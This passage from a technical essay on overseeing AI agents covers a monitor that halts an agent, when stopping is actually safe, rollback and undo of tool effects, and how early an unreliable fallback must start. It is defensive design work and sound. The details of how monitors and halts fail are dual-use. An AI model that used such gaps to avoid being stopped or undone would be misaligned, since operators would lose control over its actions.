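RiskGate can keep its limits, tighten them, or stop the agent. STOP is always available, so RiskGate always has an action to take. Marín and Chaudhary then add every state that follows a STOP to the set of acceptable states. When the system is about to leave the original set, RiskGate stops it, which keeps it in the enlarged set. They conclude that the viability kernel of the enlarged set can't be empty.

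The proof is correct, but it relies on defining stopping as safe. Halting the budget agent at $(20, 5)$ still leads to an overdraft, which the enlarged set includes. Marín and Chaudhary call their theorem "deliberately weak" and don't model what happens after a STOP, when people are meant to take over.

The argument protects the account only if the run stays in $K$ after the STOP. For the budget agent, this is true only when spending is already zero, so the monitor must first cut spending and then halt the agent as the last step of the recovery.

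Anthropic's constitution uses a sounder version of the argument. It lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, and says that refusing is always compatible with the whole list. This works because the list restricts actions. An agent can always obey "never delete a record" by doing nothing, but doing nothing may break the rule "never let the balance fall below zero". The constitution adds that refusal may still conflict with Claude's other values.

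The EU's AI Act also requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through a procedure "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects.

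Still, many office agents change nothing between tool calls, so stopping them is usually safe. Designers can make other agents safe to stop too. If the budget agent had to renew each machine every hour, halting it would end the spending automatically, and stopping would be safe from every state in $K$. Transactions similarly make database work safe to stop.

### Undo and rollback

Unlike a car, a software agent can go back by restoring an earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which a program can always cut back, from the outside world, which it can restore only partly. Restoring only one causes problems, because the context may then include a record of sending a file that no longer exists, or lack a record of a payment that went through.

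Several recent systems offer rollback. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together and keeps a memory of the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool to request a return to an earlier state, along with a lesson about what went wrong. Other systems reverse effects with further actions, such as refunding a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes one, STRATUS, that keeps a stack of executed actions and has a separate agent undo them. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that undoing effects on the outside world is rarer still.

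The most detailed evidence on what agents can undo comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, who sorted 536 agent tools into five classes:

| Class | What recovery requires | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | 333 |
| Restorable | Writing back a recorded state, before any outsider has seen or acted on the change | 31 |
| Compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | 18 |
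| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are labeled irreversible, but the labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. Some of the disagreements are about definitions, such as whether an automatic notification counts as disclosure.

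Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undo commands work. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text every time, but it also erased any edits a colleague had made since. A merge procedure kept the colleague's edits if they were in a separate paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both edits were on the same line. In Git, a system that records versions of code, the standard undo for a commit removed a colleague's later commit and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had since added.

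In the file and database cases, the result exactly matched the state before the agent's mistake, so a check for that match would have reported success. A proper test must also check whether later legitimate work survived.

One database tool made each change permanent before it returned, so a later cancel command couldn't undo it. An agent using that tool for the customer migration couldn't rely on the database to clean up after a halt. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

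These tests used small, artificial examples chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't measure how often undo fails in practice. They do show that a tool's name isn't enough to determine whether its effects are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi's software counts a change as restorable through a backup only after someone has confirmed that the backup exists. If the backup fails, the action returns to its original, more severe class.

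Rollback can give a monitor more time to intervene, because a mistake can still be reversed after the agent makes it. But this extra time runs out as other people read the agent's message, edit the same file or build on the new data. Disclosure may leave no extra time, since people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted. A monitor can add some time by holding outgoing email for ten minutes or moving files to a temporary folder before deleting them.

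### How early an unreliable fallback must start

A fallback that sometimes fails needs a head start. Suppose the monitor tries to cut the budget agent's spending every hour, but some attempts fail and leave spending unchanged for that hour. If failures are independent, these are the chances of never overdrawing the account, starting from a rate of 5:

| Balance when the cuts begin | Each cut works 90% of the time | Each cut works 99% of the time |
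|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 95% |
| 15 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 99% | over 99.9% |

At the last recoverable point, a balance of 10 units, any failure while the machines are running causes an overdraft. With the less reliable fallback, an operator who wants a 99% chance of success must begin with 20 units. Making the fallback more reliable gives a similar improvement and leaves the agent free for longer.

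The calculation is too optimistic if failures have a common cause. When the rental company's control system is down, every attempt to cut spending fails until it recovers, and a larger balance only takes longer to run out. An operator should test the fallback under the conditions in which the monitor would need it, including an outage, and arrange a second fallback that doesn't depend on the same system.
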